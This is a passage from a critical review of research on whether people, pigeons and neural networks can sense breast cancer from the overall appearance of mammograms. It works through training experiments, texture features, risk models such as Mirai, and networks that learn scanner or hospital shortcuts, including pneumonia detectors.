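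Of every 180 training images, 72 were normal, 27 showed obvious cancers and 27 showed subtle ones. The other 54 had no visible lesion. They showed either the breast opposite one with cancer or a breast one to six years before its cancer became visible, and the feedback labeled them abnormal too.

The participants took the same test three times, without feedback. It had 200 images that never appeared in training, and each appeared for half a second. Of these, 80 were normal, and there were 30 each of obvious cancers, subtle cancers, opposite breasts and prior images. The hit and false-alarm rates below are estimates from the average d′ and the average bias towards one answer.

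| | Before training | After training | 7 to 10 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean d′ | 0.274 | 0.378 | 0.255 |
| Mean AUC | 0.582 | 0.589 | 0.568 |
| Hits | 57% | 71% | 66% |
| False alarms | 46% | 57% | 56% |

The d′ rose in 12 of the 15 people, but the overall effect of training was not significant (p = 0.077), and the AUC barely changed. Most clearly, participants called more images of every kind abnormal (p < 0.001). Raat and colleagues suggest that participants may have been trying not to miss cancers. But 60% of the training images were abnormal, so the feedback also rewarded calling images abnormal. After training, participants got roughly 60% of the test images right, which is what they would have scored by calling every image abnormal.

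This leaning might also have raised d′, which assumes that impressions of normal and abnormal images follow bell curves of equal width. If the novices' impressions of abnormal images varied less than their impressions of normal ones, a lower cut-off would raise d′ without any gain in skill. The AUC avoids this problem because it covers every cut-off. Raat and colleagues preferred d′ because they had told participants to treat 50 as the boundary, but the flat AUC is a reason to doubt that the group as a whole learned much.

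### Nine people who seemed to learn

Raat and colleagues then correlated each person's d′ with session number over the nine training sessions. They called the nine people with a positive correlation "learners" and the six with a negative one "non-learners". The learners' test d′ rose by 0.209 (p = 0.009) to an average of 0.43, and it reached 0.57 on the images without a visible lesion. A week later, their average was no longer significantly higher than before training.

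Raat and colleagues checked whether it was circular to pick out the people who improved and then report their improvement. They simulated 1,000 experiments with 15 raters who answered at random, and split the raters by the same rule. The simulated learners gained only 0.001 on average. This addresses one form of the problem well. The split used the training images and the gain was measured on separate test images, so luck in individual answers could not carry over from one to the other.

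The simulated raters' performance doesn't vary from day to day, though, as real people's does. Each participant took the first test on the first day of training, just before the session, and the second test on the last day, just after the session. Someone who was tired on the first day and alert on the last would tend to show an upward trend in training and score higher on the second test without having learned anything.

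This effect could be large. Suppose that nobody learns, but that each person's d′ varies from day to day with a standard deviation of σ. The sign of the trend depends on a weighted sum of the nine scores, with weights running from −4 for the first session to +4 for the last. Among people whose trend happens to be positive, the expected gain from the first day to the last is

(8/√60) × √(2/π) × σ ≈ 0.82σ

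If σ were 0.2, the "learners" would gain about 0.16 by selection alone, most of the 0.209 that the real learners gained. The reported averages fit this explanation fairly well, since they imply that the non-learners fell from about 0.35 to 0.30, while the learners started lower, at 0.22. Nine out of 15 is also unsurprising, because 15 coin tosses give nine or more heads about 30% of the time.

The whole group's d′ rose by 0.1, which good and bad days would not explain. The number of people whose ratings beat chance in Raat and colleagues' tests also rose, from 5 to 11. So some people probably learned something. But participants took the second test straight after 720 practice images and the other two without any warm-up. Raat and colleagues interpret the later decline as a sign that participants' vision had become tuned to the images, since they would have remembered a simple rule. The decline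 could equally mean that part of the gain was a warm-up effect.

### Disease or database

The learners may have picked up on something other than disease. The prior images came from the York laboratory's collection, assembled with York Hospital, while all the other images, including every normal one, came from the OPTIMAM research database. In training, any visible peculiarity of the York images therefore always appeared with the label "abnormal". The reported repetition rates imply that each prior image appeared about three times, so York images made up about a quarter of the abnormal images in training.

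The images also came from six scanner models, with three quarters from one, the Lorad Selenia. Raat and colleagues give these shares for the whole collection but not for each kind of image, so it is unclear whether some machines supplied more of the abnormal ones. A radiologist graded breast density in the test images, and density was not significantly related to the kind of image (p = 0.648). Raat and colleagues do not report matching the images by machine or date, or ensuring that no woman had images in both the training set and the test.

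Some of the learners' results look odd if they were detecting disease. Their d′ was 0.57 on images without a visible lesion but only 0.43 on average over all kinds. They must therefore have done worse on the images with visible lesions, at about 0.36 if each kind counted equally. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, this is the wrong way round, because a breast with a tumour should have whatever signal is in the surrounding tissue and the tumour as well. (The abstract gives visible lesions as the easiest, which could still be true of the obvious ones if the learners did very badly on the subtle ones.)

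The comparison with experts is also odd. Raat and colleagues cite a d′ of 0.59 for radiologists on opposite breasts and 0.21 on prior images, so an equal mix of the two should give about 0.4. The learners apparently did better than that after about nine hours of practice, but fell far short of the 0.88 to 1.14 that radiologists reach on visible lesions. Raat and colleagues see the similar scores on lesion-free images as support for the training, but a cue from the source of the images would produce the same pattern. Such a cue might also help explain why the learners scored above chance on the lesion-free images before any training, when earlier experiments had found that untrained people could not sense the gist at all.

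The source of the images probably can't fully explain the learners' performance. If they had been guessing on the opposite breasts, they would have had to call well over 90% of the prior images abnormal to reach 0.57 on the two kinds together. A cue that strong would have been hard to miss. Scoring the opposite breasts alone would be the cleanest check, because those images came from the same database as the normal ones, but Raat and colleagues combined them with the prior images in their results.

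### The same images shown to a neural network

Raat and colleagues also ran their images through a network that Wu, Phang and colleagues had trained on over 200,000 screening exams (*Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists’ Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, 2019). The basic version scores the breast image. Another version also receives heatmaps from a second network, which estimates how likely each small patch of the mammogram is to contain cancer. The table gives AUCs against normal images for the 200-image test and for the 5,668 images the novices had trained on.

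| Kind of image | Test, basic | Test, with heatmaps | Larger set, basic | Larger set, with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious cancer | 0.844 | 0.885 | 0.839 | 0.897 |
| Subtle cancer | 0.701 | 0.803 | 0.689 | 0.738 |
| No visible lesion | 0.505 | 0.683 | 0.582 | 0.598 |

Raat and colleagues emphasise the AUC of 0.505, which is chance level, and conclude that neural networks still do not match human skill on images without a visible lesion. That conclusion seems too strong. The test had only 60 such images, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.60, and on the larger set the same network was slightly but clearly better than chance. The learners' d′ of 0.57 converts to an AUC of about 0.66, which is no better than the 0.683 for the version with heatmaps. The network did have more detailed images, though, and the people had only half a second to look at each one.

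A more basic problem with using this comparison to judge how well people and networks learn from labels is that they learned from opposite labels. Wu and colleagues labelled a breast as cancerous only if a biopsy within 120 days of the mammogram found cancer in that breast. A healthy breast opposite a cancer therefore counted as free of cancer, and so did a breast that would develop cancer years later. The novices were told that both were abnormal. A network's low scores for these images are consistent with the labels it was trained on.

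After training, the correlation between the learners' average ratings and the network's scores rose from 0.105 to 0.207 for the basic version of the network and from 0.198 to 0.318 for the version with heatmaps. Raat and colleagues suggest that the learners and the network were using some of the same features. But half of the abnormal test images contained visible cancers, so agreement would also have risen if the learners had got better only at noticing lumps.

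All this concerns a 2019 network built to find cancers present at the time of the mammogram. Newer software measures texture across the whole breast, and *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* describes using these measurements to predict which mammograms will strike radiologists as abnormal.

### Learning to see obvious lesions

Novices learn much more when there is a lesion to see and time to look for it. In *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, Hegdé (2020) trained 14 people on mammograms that contained either a cancer or a benign finding suspicious enough that doctors had called the woman back. The cancers were all masses or clusters of calcifications, and the marked region in every image was at least 200 pixels wide. Participants could look for as long as they liked, and they heard a sound only after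 a correct answer.

Training continued until a participant had a d′ of at least 1.35 in three consecutive blocks of 48 images. This took 24.7 blocks on average, or about 1,190 images, though Raat and colleagues give the figure as about 600. Every participant then did significantly better than before training on 48 images that Hegdé had set aside, and the best d′ values across his experiments were between 2.5 and 3. Three more people had dropped out of the main experiment. Everyone who left the study was below the target when they left, so the results do not show that everyone can learn this.

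Hegdé covered the letters and numbers on the films, which removed one possible shortcut. However, each breast appeared in two views, and he does not say whether both views always went into the same set. If they did not, participants may have seen one view of a breast in training and the other in the test.

The eye movements are more convincing evidence than the scores that participants learned to look for cancer. Before training, participants looked at conspicuous parts of the breast, such as dense tissue, whether or not these were related to cancer. After training, their last small eye movement before answering tended to land in the region that radiologists had marked. When Hegdé asked three of the participants to click on the cancer, their clicks shifted the same way. Nobody had told them where any cancer was, so they had worked out from right-or-wrong feedback which part of the image mattered.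 A participant who relied on the film's grain or brightness would have had no reason to look there.

Seeing the location might speed this up. In a second experiment, 11 people saw the outline of the marked region after each answer, and they needed only 14.9 blocks. Hegdé cautions that he did not design the experiments to isolate the cause. The second group also had a sharper screen.

*Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020) tested which part of the image such learning depends on. Over four days, 60 novices practised choosing which of two chest X-rays contained a tumour and clicking on the tumour, and they saw the right answers each time. Their improvement carried over to new X-rays when they saw the whole image. Little of it carried over when they saw only a square cut around the tumour, or only the X-ray with the tumour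 cut out. It carried over well when the square was twice as wide and included some of the surrounding tissue.

These novices apparently learned how a tumour differs from the tissue next to it, much as Carmody, Nodine and Kundel found with radiologists and lung nodules. If they had learned a signal spread over the whole lung, they should have done better than they did when the tumour was cut out. Four days may be too short to learn such a signal, and the feedback on location gave them little reason to look for one.

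### Knowing and guessing

The experiment that comes closest to reproducing experts' half-second performance used microscope images of skin. DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues trained 20 undergraduates to recognise normal skin and four kinds of abnormality, including inflammation and abnormal growth (*Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 2023). Training took 45 minutes on average. After each answer, the program gave the correct category and highlighted the diseased area, so the students received more information than a label.

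They then saw 288 images for half a second each and judged them normal or abnormal. Their d′ was 1.06, about what radiologists score on mammograms, though the two tasks may not be equally hard. It was 1.10 for images they had seen in training and 1.03 for new ones, so they had not simply memorised the pictures.

After each answer, the students reported whether they had known it or guessed. They called 45% of their answers guesses, but even on these their d′ was 0.68, compared with 1.44 when they said they knew. DiGirolamo and colleagues interpret this as two separable components, one conscious and one unconscious. They suggest that this could settle the dispute between Kundel's and Evans's theories, because a single glance may produce both an impression with a location and a vague sense that something is wrong.

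A single signal could also explain why people do better than chance when they say they are guessing, so this result does not establish two components. If that signal has a d′ of 1.06, and people say they guessed on the 45% of images where their impression falls closest to the cut-off, the standard model predicts a d′ of about 0.43 for guesses and 1.66 for the other answers. The observed values of 0.68 and 1.44 are closer together, as they would be if people judged their own certainty imperfectly.

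The better evidence for two components comes from how the students learned. Those who needed fewer normal images to reach the training target later did better on the answers they said they knew (correlation −0.66). This fits Kundel's idea that readers compare an image with a mental template of a normal one. Guesses showed no such link, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of a link by about four to one. These results suggest two processes, but the support is thin because it comes from only 20 people.

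DiGirolamo and colleagues also asked the students which of the four abnormalities an image showed. When the students correctly called an image abnormal, they named the right abnormality 35% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They did almost as well (34%) when they said they were guessing. Telling these conditions apart requires details from the diseased area, so the students took in at least some local detail in half a second.

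### What pigeons transferred and what they memorised

Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, gave pigeons three tasks: sorting microscope slides of breast tissue into benign and malignant, picking out sections of mammograms with calcifications, and sorting masses on mammograms into benign and malignant. A pigeon pecked at the image on a touchscreen and then at a blue or yellow button. It got food for choosing the correct button. After a wrong choice, the same image came back until the bird chose correctly.

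Pigeons can remember more than 1,800 pictures, so they could score well on the training images by memorising them. Levenson and colleagues therefore divided the images for each task into two sets, trained some birds on each, and tested every bird on the set it had not seen, where guessing would score 50% on average. They mixed the new images with familiar ones and gave food for either answer to a new image, so that the birds could not learn the right answers during the test. Each task had four birds, and another four saw the slides without colour.

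| Task | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, full colour | 87% | 85% |
| Tissue slides, one hue, brightness matched | 85% | 70% |
| Calcifications, first test day | 83% | 69% |
| Masses, first test day | 71% | 50% |

The birds had clearly learned something general about the slides, but they may have relied on brightness and contrast, because the malignant slides tended to be darker and have more contrast. Levenson and colleagues therefore trained new birds on single-hue slides, after adjusting brightness and contrast by hand to make the benign and malignant slides similar. These birds were 15 percentage points less accurate on new slides than the birds that saw full colour. They still did better than chance, so tissue structure was enough for part of the skill.

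It is hard to say whether the lost 15 points came from a shortcut, because colour and brightness depend both on the number of cells in the tissue, which is a real sign of cancer, and on how the slide took up the stain, which is not. The birds' mistakes suggest that they used cell density. The benign slide they found hardest had unusually many cells, and one of the cancers they often missed had unusually few.

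The birds were also sensitive to image quality. When Levenson and colleagues compressed familiar slides to about a fifteenth of their file size, accuracy fell from 94% to 79%. It recovered to 92% once the birds got feedback on the compressed versions.

Pooling the pigeons' answers gave an AUC of 0.99 on the slides, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for individual birds. This improvement shows that the birds made different mistakes. It is only weak evidence of how well a flock would do on new patients, because the birds had already trained on all 48 slides used to calculate the pooled AUC.

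When the pigeons looked for calcifications, their accuracy on new images stayed at about 72% over the next four days. The researchers point out that finding white specks on a cluttered background is much like finding seeds on the ground. Radiologists had correctly identified 70% of the same images with calcifications and 97% of those without, but they searched whole mammograms, while the pigeons saw only small pieces.

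The birds' training on masses, however, did not carry over to new images. After 80 days, two birds had reached about 80% correct on the familiar images and the other two about 60%. On new masses they scored 50% on the first day and averaged 44% over the next four, so even the two best birds had only memorised the pictures. Radiologists get about 80% of these masses right, so the images do contain usable information.

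Pigeons may still be able to learn to judge masses. Each bird trained on only ten malignant and ten benign examples, shown in six orientations, and a learner with a good memory can classify 20 pictures correctly without finding a general rule. Raat and colleagues write that pigeons could not detect cancer before a lesion was visible, but Levenson and colleagues did not test them on that.

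## Software that measures texture across the whole breast

If radiologists sense something spread through the breast, software should be able to measure it. Researchers usually try this with texture features, which are numbers that summarise how brightness varies over an image. A fixed formula defines each feature, so anyone can work out what it responds to. This is rarely possible with a neural network. But brightness depends on both the woman's tissue and the machine that took the image, and no formula can separate the two by itself.

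### Two kinds of texture feature

First-order features don't depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling the pixels wouldn't change them. The software lists the brightness of every pixel in the breast and calculates, for example, the standard deviation, the range, the skewness (whether the values trail off further towards bright or dark) and the kurtosis (how common extreme values are).

Co-occurrence features depend on which pixels lie near each other. They come from the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often a pixel of one brightness has a pixel of another brightness at a fixed distance and direction. Take two images of four by four pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. The rows of the first are 0000, 0000, 0011 and 0011, so its bright pixels form a clump. The rows of the second are 0100, 0010, 0100 and 0010, so its bright pixels are scattered. Both have 12 dark and 4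 bright pixels, and all their first-order features are identical. Counting each pixel together with its right-hand neighbour gives 12 pairs per image and two different matrices:

| | Clumped: right pixel 0 | Clumped: right pixel 1 | Scattered: right pixel 0 | Scattered: right pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pixel 0 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Left pixel 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Each co-occurrence feature condenses such a matrix into one number. Cluster shade, for example, is

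S = Σ p(i, j) (i + j − μ)³

where p(i, j) is the share of pairs with brightness i on the left and j on the right, and μ is the average of i + j over all pairs. For the clumped image μ is 0.5, and S = [8(−0.5)³ + 2(0.5)³ + 2(1.5)³] / 12 = 0.5. For the scattered image S is about −0.07. A high cluster shade therefore indicates bright patches on a mostly dark background.

### Predicting which mammograms look abnormal

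*Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* tested whether such features explain the gist. Thirteen readers, chosen because they had done well in an earlier gist experiment, rated 4,191 single-breast mammograms after seeing each for half a second. The researchers averaged the ratings for each image and kept the images in the highest and lowest quarters. They calculated 130 features for each image, 20 first-order and 110 from co-occurrence matrices at five pixel distances. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees, to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on images left out of training.

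The AUC was 0.79 for all kinds of image together. Separate models for each kind reached 0.82 for normal images, 0.83 for prior images without visible signs and 0.69 for images with cancer. The researchers suggest the AUC for cancer images is low because only 71 of them had low ratings, against 545 with high ones. Readers may also have glimpsed some of the tumours, which would barely change features averaged over the whole breast.

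These AUCs measure agreement with the readers, not accuracy in detecting cancer. The AUC of 0.82 for normal images means that texture predicts which healthy breasts look suspicious to radiologists, so at least some of what they respond to is not evidence of disease.

Leaving out the middle half of the images also makes the task easier. If the software's scores and the readers' ratings follow a joint normal distribution, an AUC of 0.79 between the extreme quarters corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42. With that correlation, the AUC would have been about 0.69 if the researchers had split all the images at the median.

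The most useful features were cluster shade, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and range. The researchers randomly divided images from six manufacturers' machines between training and testing. If readers find one manufacturer's images more suspicious, the software could have learned to recognise that manufacturer.

### How processing changes the same features

This worry is realistic because manufacturers' software alters a mammogram before a radiologist sees it. *Radiomic features of breast parenchyma* (Sansone, Grassi and colleagues, 2021) compared raw and processed versions of the same mammograms from 165 women, all taken on one type of machine. Both versions came from the same X-ray exposure, so only the processing differed. Of 74 texture features, 66 changed significantly in dense tissue, and all 74 did in the rest of the breast.

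A uniform change would matter less, because the women would stay in the same order. The table shows how well processing preserved this order for features like those that predicted the gist, with a rank correlation of 1 meaning no change in order.

| Feature | Rank correlation, dense tissue | Rank correlation, other tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster shade | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Variance (the standard deviation squared) | 0.44 | 0.94 |
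| Range | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Kurtosis | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Skewness | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Cluster shade agreed poorly between raw and processed images in both kinds of tissue. A woman with a high value on the raw image could easily have an ordinary one after processing. Cluster shade also cubes differences in brightness, so software that doubles the contrast multiplies it by eight. That would not change how women imaged on the same machine rank, but it would shift their values relative to those of women imaged on other machines. Sansone and colleagues did not compare manufacturers, and two manufacturers' processed images probably differ less from each other than a raw image does from a processed one.

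*Assessment of Influencing Factors and Robustness of Computable Image Texture Features* (Andrade, Gifford and Das, 2025) found that texture values also depend on how many grey levels the software uses, the distance between paired pixels and the size of the region measured. A distance of 11 pixels spans 0.94 millimetres in an image with 85-micrometre pixels but 1.1 millimetres in one with 100-micrometre pixels. *Incorporating Robustness to Imaging Physics into Radiomic Feature Selection* recommends choosing features that vary little with contrast, noise and sharpness before using them to estimate cancer risk.

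### Whether a glance adds to a careful look

What radiologists sense in half a second helps patients only if a careful reading misses it. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) asked 19 radiologists to rate 60 cases, 19 of them cancers. The radiologists rated the cases first after a half-second view and later under ordinary conditions, without knowing that the cases were the same. Their average AUC was 0.77 after the half-second view and 0.90 under ordinary conditions.

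Among the cancers, the two sets of ratings were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.012 (p = 0.82). Among the normal cases, the correlation was 0.238 (p < 0.001), so a suspicious first impression may contribute to false alarms. The paper gives two confidence intervals for the 0.238 correlation, one of which does not contain it. Multiplying each radiologist's two ratings together raised the AUC by about 3% on average and lowered it for only two of the 19 radiologists.

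This gain does not prove that the glance picks up a separate signal, because the two sets of ratings used different scales. The careful ratings used a five-point scale, while the half-second ratings ran from 0 to 100. A radiologist who gave two cases the same careful rating may still have found one slightly more worrying, and the half-second rating could capture that difference. Asking for the careful ratings on a 0-to-100 scale would have tested this.

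In the second experiment, 53 radiologists glanced at 80 cases (20 cancers, 40 benign findings and 20 normal). The researchers combined the radiologists' average rating with the score of a neural network that scans a mammogram patch by patch for lesions. The AUC was 0.76 for the radiologists' average, 0.79 for the network and 0.88 for the combination. With only 20 cancers, the confidence intervals overlap (0.63 to 0.89 for the network, 0.79 to 0.94 for the combination).

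Under the standard bell-curve model, AUCs of 0.76 and 0.79 correspond to d′ values of 1.00 and 1.14. If the two sources make independent errors, the best combination has a d′ of √(1.00² + 1.14²) = 1.52, or an AUC of 0.86. The observed AUC of 0.88 is close to this, so the radiologists and the network apparently made largely different mistakes. But two detectors that both look for lumps can also make different mistakes, and the cancers were visible on these images, so the experiment cannot show that the radiologists' contribution came from the surrounding tissue.

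### Predicting cancer from mammograms that look normal

Neural networks can also look for signs of future cancer without human ratings. The best-known is Mirai, which Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021) described in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*. They trained it on about 211,000 examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. It uses the four standard views of a woman's breasts to estimate her risk of cancer for each of the next five years. Its five-year AUC was 0.76 in Boston, 0.78 at a hospital in Sweden and 0.79 at one in Taiwan.

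Some of those cancers were already visible. For cancers diagnosed within a year, the Boston radiologists' own assessments had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. Over five years, the radiologists' AUC fell to 0.62. Mirai's AUC also depends on which mammograms are included. *Deep Learning Approaches with Digital Mammography for Evaluating Breast Cancer Risk* summarises an international validation of Mirai at seven sites, including Emory University. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) retested Mirai at Emory in *AsymMirai*. When they removed diagnostic mammograms, which doctors usually order because something already seems wrong, Mirai's five-year AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.71.

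A cleaner test uses only mammograms that radiologists have read as negative. In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran Mirai and three company models on 112,621 such mammograms from two English screening sites. Over the next five years, 1,225 of the women developed cancer. The researchers agreed with the companies to hide which model was which.

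| Model | AUC, Philips site | AUC, GE site | AUC, cancer found before the next screening | AUC, cancer found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL-1 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| DL-2 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| DL-3 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| DL-4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The 4% of women with the highest DL-1 scores accounted for about 20% of the future cancers. About 5.3% of this group developed cancer, compared with 1.1% of all the women. These models do much better than radiologists' half-second ratings of prior images, but the models see four views in full detail and were tested on different images.

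Each site used one model of machine, so recognising the manufacturer could not have helped a network rank the women there. The researchers also included nearly everyone whose examination the software could process, instead of taking cancers from one archive and normals from another. Age explains little, since the median was 59 for women who developed cancer and for those who did not.

Three of the four models did better on cancers that appeared before the next screening, which suggests that their performance came partly from detecting small tumours that radiologists had overlooked. They still performed well above chance on the later cancers, most of which doctors found about three years or more after the mammogram.

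### What the networks respond to

*Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* describes Mirai's success as largely unexplained. Donnelly and colleagues found one clue when they replaced the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other. Mirai then consistently predicted low risk, even when the mirrored breast contained a lesion that needed follow-up.

This intervention bears on both explanations of whole-breast texture, because mirroring keeps the scanner's grain, the breast density and any diffuse sign of disease but removes all differences between the two sides. None of the properties it keeps was enough to produce a high score, so Mirai apparently needs asymmetry to predict high risk. Radiologists, by contrast, can sense abnormality in a single breast with nothing to compare it to. The test is limited because no real woman has perfectly mirrored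 breasts, and a network may behave oddly on such images. Texture could also still affect the order of the low scores.

To test asymmetry alone, Donnelly and colleagues built a simpler model that compares matching places in the two breasts and scores the largest difference. Its scores correlated with Mirai's at about 0.7, so they account for about half of the variation in Mirai's scores. Its five-year AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.71 for Mirai.

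Comparing the two breasts gives some protection against scanner effects. Suppose that a machine multiplies each tissue value t by a gain g and adds a constant s. The difference between left and right is then

(g t_L + s) − (g t_R + s) = g (t_L − t_R)

Comparing the two breasts cancels a constant offset but not the gain, so a machine with higher contrast makes every asymmetry look larger. Processing can also create asymmetry. Sansone and colleagues found that the two breasts matched better on raw images than on processed ones. The comparison also introduces new shortcut cues, and some of the asymmetry model's false alarms came from a badly positioned breast or an implant visible in only one of the two images.

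Several later models are designed to compare the two breasts. *STA-Risk* (2025) uses differences between them and changes over time. *Mammo-FM* (2025) adds an asymmetry-based risk predictor to a foundation model and trains the predictor to reproduce Mirai's scores. The paper warns that the predictor may inherit Mirai's biases.

Explicitly comparing the two breasts may not be essential, however. In *MamaDino*, Santeramo, Zubarev and Jug (2026) trained a network to predict cancer within three years, using British screening images. Its AUC was 0.727 when it scored each breast separately and took the higher score, and 0.736 with a component that compared the breasts. Fine detail mattered much more, since shrinking the images from 512 to 224 pixels across lowered the AUC from 0.727 to 0.638. Breast density would still be visible in the smaller images, so density alone probably does not account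 for the higher AUC.

### New hospitals and new scanners

According to MIT's *Robust artificial intelligence tools to predict future cancer*, models trained in the ordinary way gave inconsistent predictions before and after a single hospital changed its mammography machines. Yala and colleagues therefore trained a second network to identify the machine from Mirai's internal representation, and adjusted Mirai until the second network could no longer do so. This adjustment reduced another classifier's AUC for identifying the machine from Mirai's risk score from 0.76 to 0.50, which is chance level.

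That removes a machine's overall effect on the scores, but Mirai may still rank women better on some machines than on others. All the Boston training images came from Hologic machines. Santeramo and colleagues compared Mirai with their own model, MamaDino, on images taken three years before a diagnosis. They matched women with and without a later cancer by age and machine manufacturer, both at the four services that supplied MamaDino's training data and at a new one in Oxford.

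| Model | AUC, four services, Hologic | AUC, Oxford, Hologic | AUC, Oxford, GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MamaDino | 0.740 | 0.679 | 0.669 |
| Mirai | 0.722 | 0.705 | 0.622 |

Mirai did worse on images from GE machines, and the gap at Oxford was larger than chance would usually produce. MamaDino's AUC on Hologic images was 0.061 lower at Oxford, a hospital unfamiliar to it, than at the four services. Its AUC on Oxford's GE images was only another 0.010 lower. Most of MamaDino's drop at Oxford therefore came from something other than the manufacturer, such as the women screened there or the way the hospital used its machines.

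*Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a similar difference for Mirai in Mexican women. The C-index, a version of AUC that accounts for when cancers appear, was 0.63 on Hologic machines and 0.55 on IMS machines. The intervals are wide (0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.7), so this result adds little evidence.

A network can encode where an image came from without using that information. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, prepared images from three collections in the same way and passed them through the same frozen network. A simple classifier then identified the collection with an AUC of 0.9998. One collection consisted of scanned films, so the result is weak evidence about differences between modern scanners.

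They also trained a classifier on a Canadian screening collection, with and without extra abnormal images from the other two collections. The extra images lowered its AUC on Canadian women from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. The researchers suggest that the classifier may have learned to detect where an image came from, because every foreign image in training was abnormal.

Their own results count against this. A classifier that had learned "foreign means abnormal" should score close to 1 on a test where, again, all the foreign images are abnormal and all the normal images are Canadian, but it scored about 0.65 on such tests. The foreign cancers were also easier to see than typical screening cancers, so the classifier may instead have learned to look for more obvious lesions.

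### A design that would separate the explanations

A network that finds future cancer in a normal-looking mammogram may be responding to diffuse changes in the tissue, to a small lesion that radiologists overlooked, or to the scanner. Three checks together would distinguish these explanations. The first compares women who later developed cancer with women who did not, all imaged on the same machines, with the same software and in the same period. The second scores only the breast opposite the one where cancer later appeared. The third repeats both comparisons on a make of scanner that was not in the training data.

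| Test | If it responds to tissue | If it responds to an overlooked lesion | If it responds to the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast with the later cancer, same machines | Above chance | Above chance | Chance |
| Opposite breast, same machines | Above chance | Chance | Chance |
| Opposite breast, different machines for the two groups | Above chance | Chance | Above chance |
| Opposite breast, same machines of a new make | Above chance, perhaps weaker | Chance | Chance |

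A poor result on the new make would be hard to interpret, because a blurrier image can also hide a real sign. A good result would be more informative. The studies made these checks:

| Source | Same make in both groups | Opposite breast alone | New make at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* | No | No | No |
| Gandomkar and colleagues (2021) | Not described | No | No |
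| Yala and colleagues | No, but removed machine identity from the scores | No | New hospitals, not tested by make |
| Donnelly and colleagues | No | No, but mirrored one breast | New hospital, 92% Hologic |
| Santeramo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes for Mirai; MamaDino had seen a few GE images |
| Rothwell and colleagues | Yes, one make per site | No | Yes for Mirai |

Rothwell and colleagues hid the models' names, but even the weakest of the four was clearly above chance at both sites, so Mirai must have been too. Mirai had trained only on Hologic images, and at each site it ranked women who had all been imaged on a single make other than Hologic. It therefore could not have succeeded by recognising the make.

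Without scores for the opposite breast alone, it is unclear how much of that success comes from diffuse tissue changes and how much from overlooked lesions. MamaDino could supply such scores, since it rates each breast before combining the ratings. But Santeramo and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, labelled healthy breasts opposite a cancer as negative in training, so scores no better than chance might only reflect those labels. A fair test would need a network trained without those breasts.

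## Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

The best evidence that networks use an image's origin to predict disease comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. They copied the design of CheXNet, a pneumonia detector whose developers had tested it on new images from the same hospital as its training data.

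| Source | X-rays | With pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

Part of this difference is real. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Another part comes from the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports, because it counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

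### How far the hospital alone gets

Suppose that a program ignores the contents of the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score. Its AUC depends on only two numbers: p, the share of images with pneumonia that come from Mount Sinai, and q, the share of images without pneumonia that come from there. If we draw one image with pneumonia and one without, there are three possibilities:

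| Pair | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia from Mount Sinai, other from NIH | p(1 − q) | Right order |
| Both from the same hospital | pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) | Tie, which counts as half |
| Pneumonia from NIH, other from Mount Sinai | (1 − p)q | Wrong order |

The AUC is the probability of the right order plus half the probability of a tie:

AUC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (1 + p − q) / 2

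In the full dataset, p is 14,515 out of 15,868, or 0.915, and q is 27,881 out of 138,648, or 0.201. This gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images, which were about a fifth of the total and had slightly different proportions. A program that uses no information about the lungs can therefore reach an AUC that would look respectable for a pneumonia detector.

### The fall from 0.931 to 0.815

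Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested all three on new patients from each source.

| Training images | AUC, Mount Sinai and NIH together | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, NIH | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

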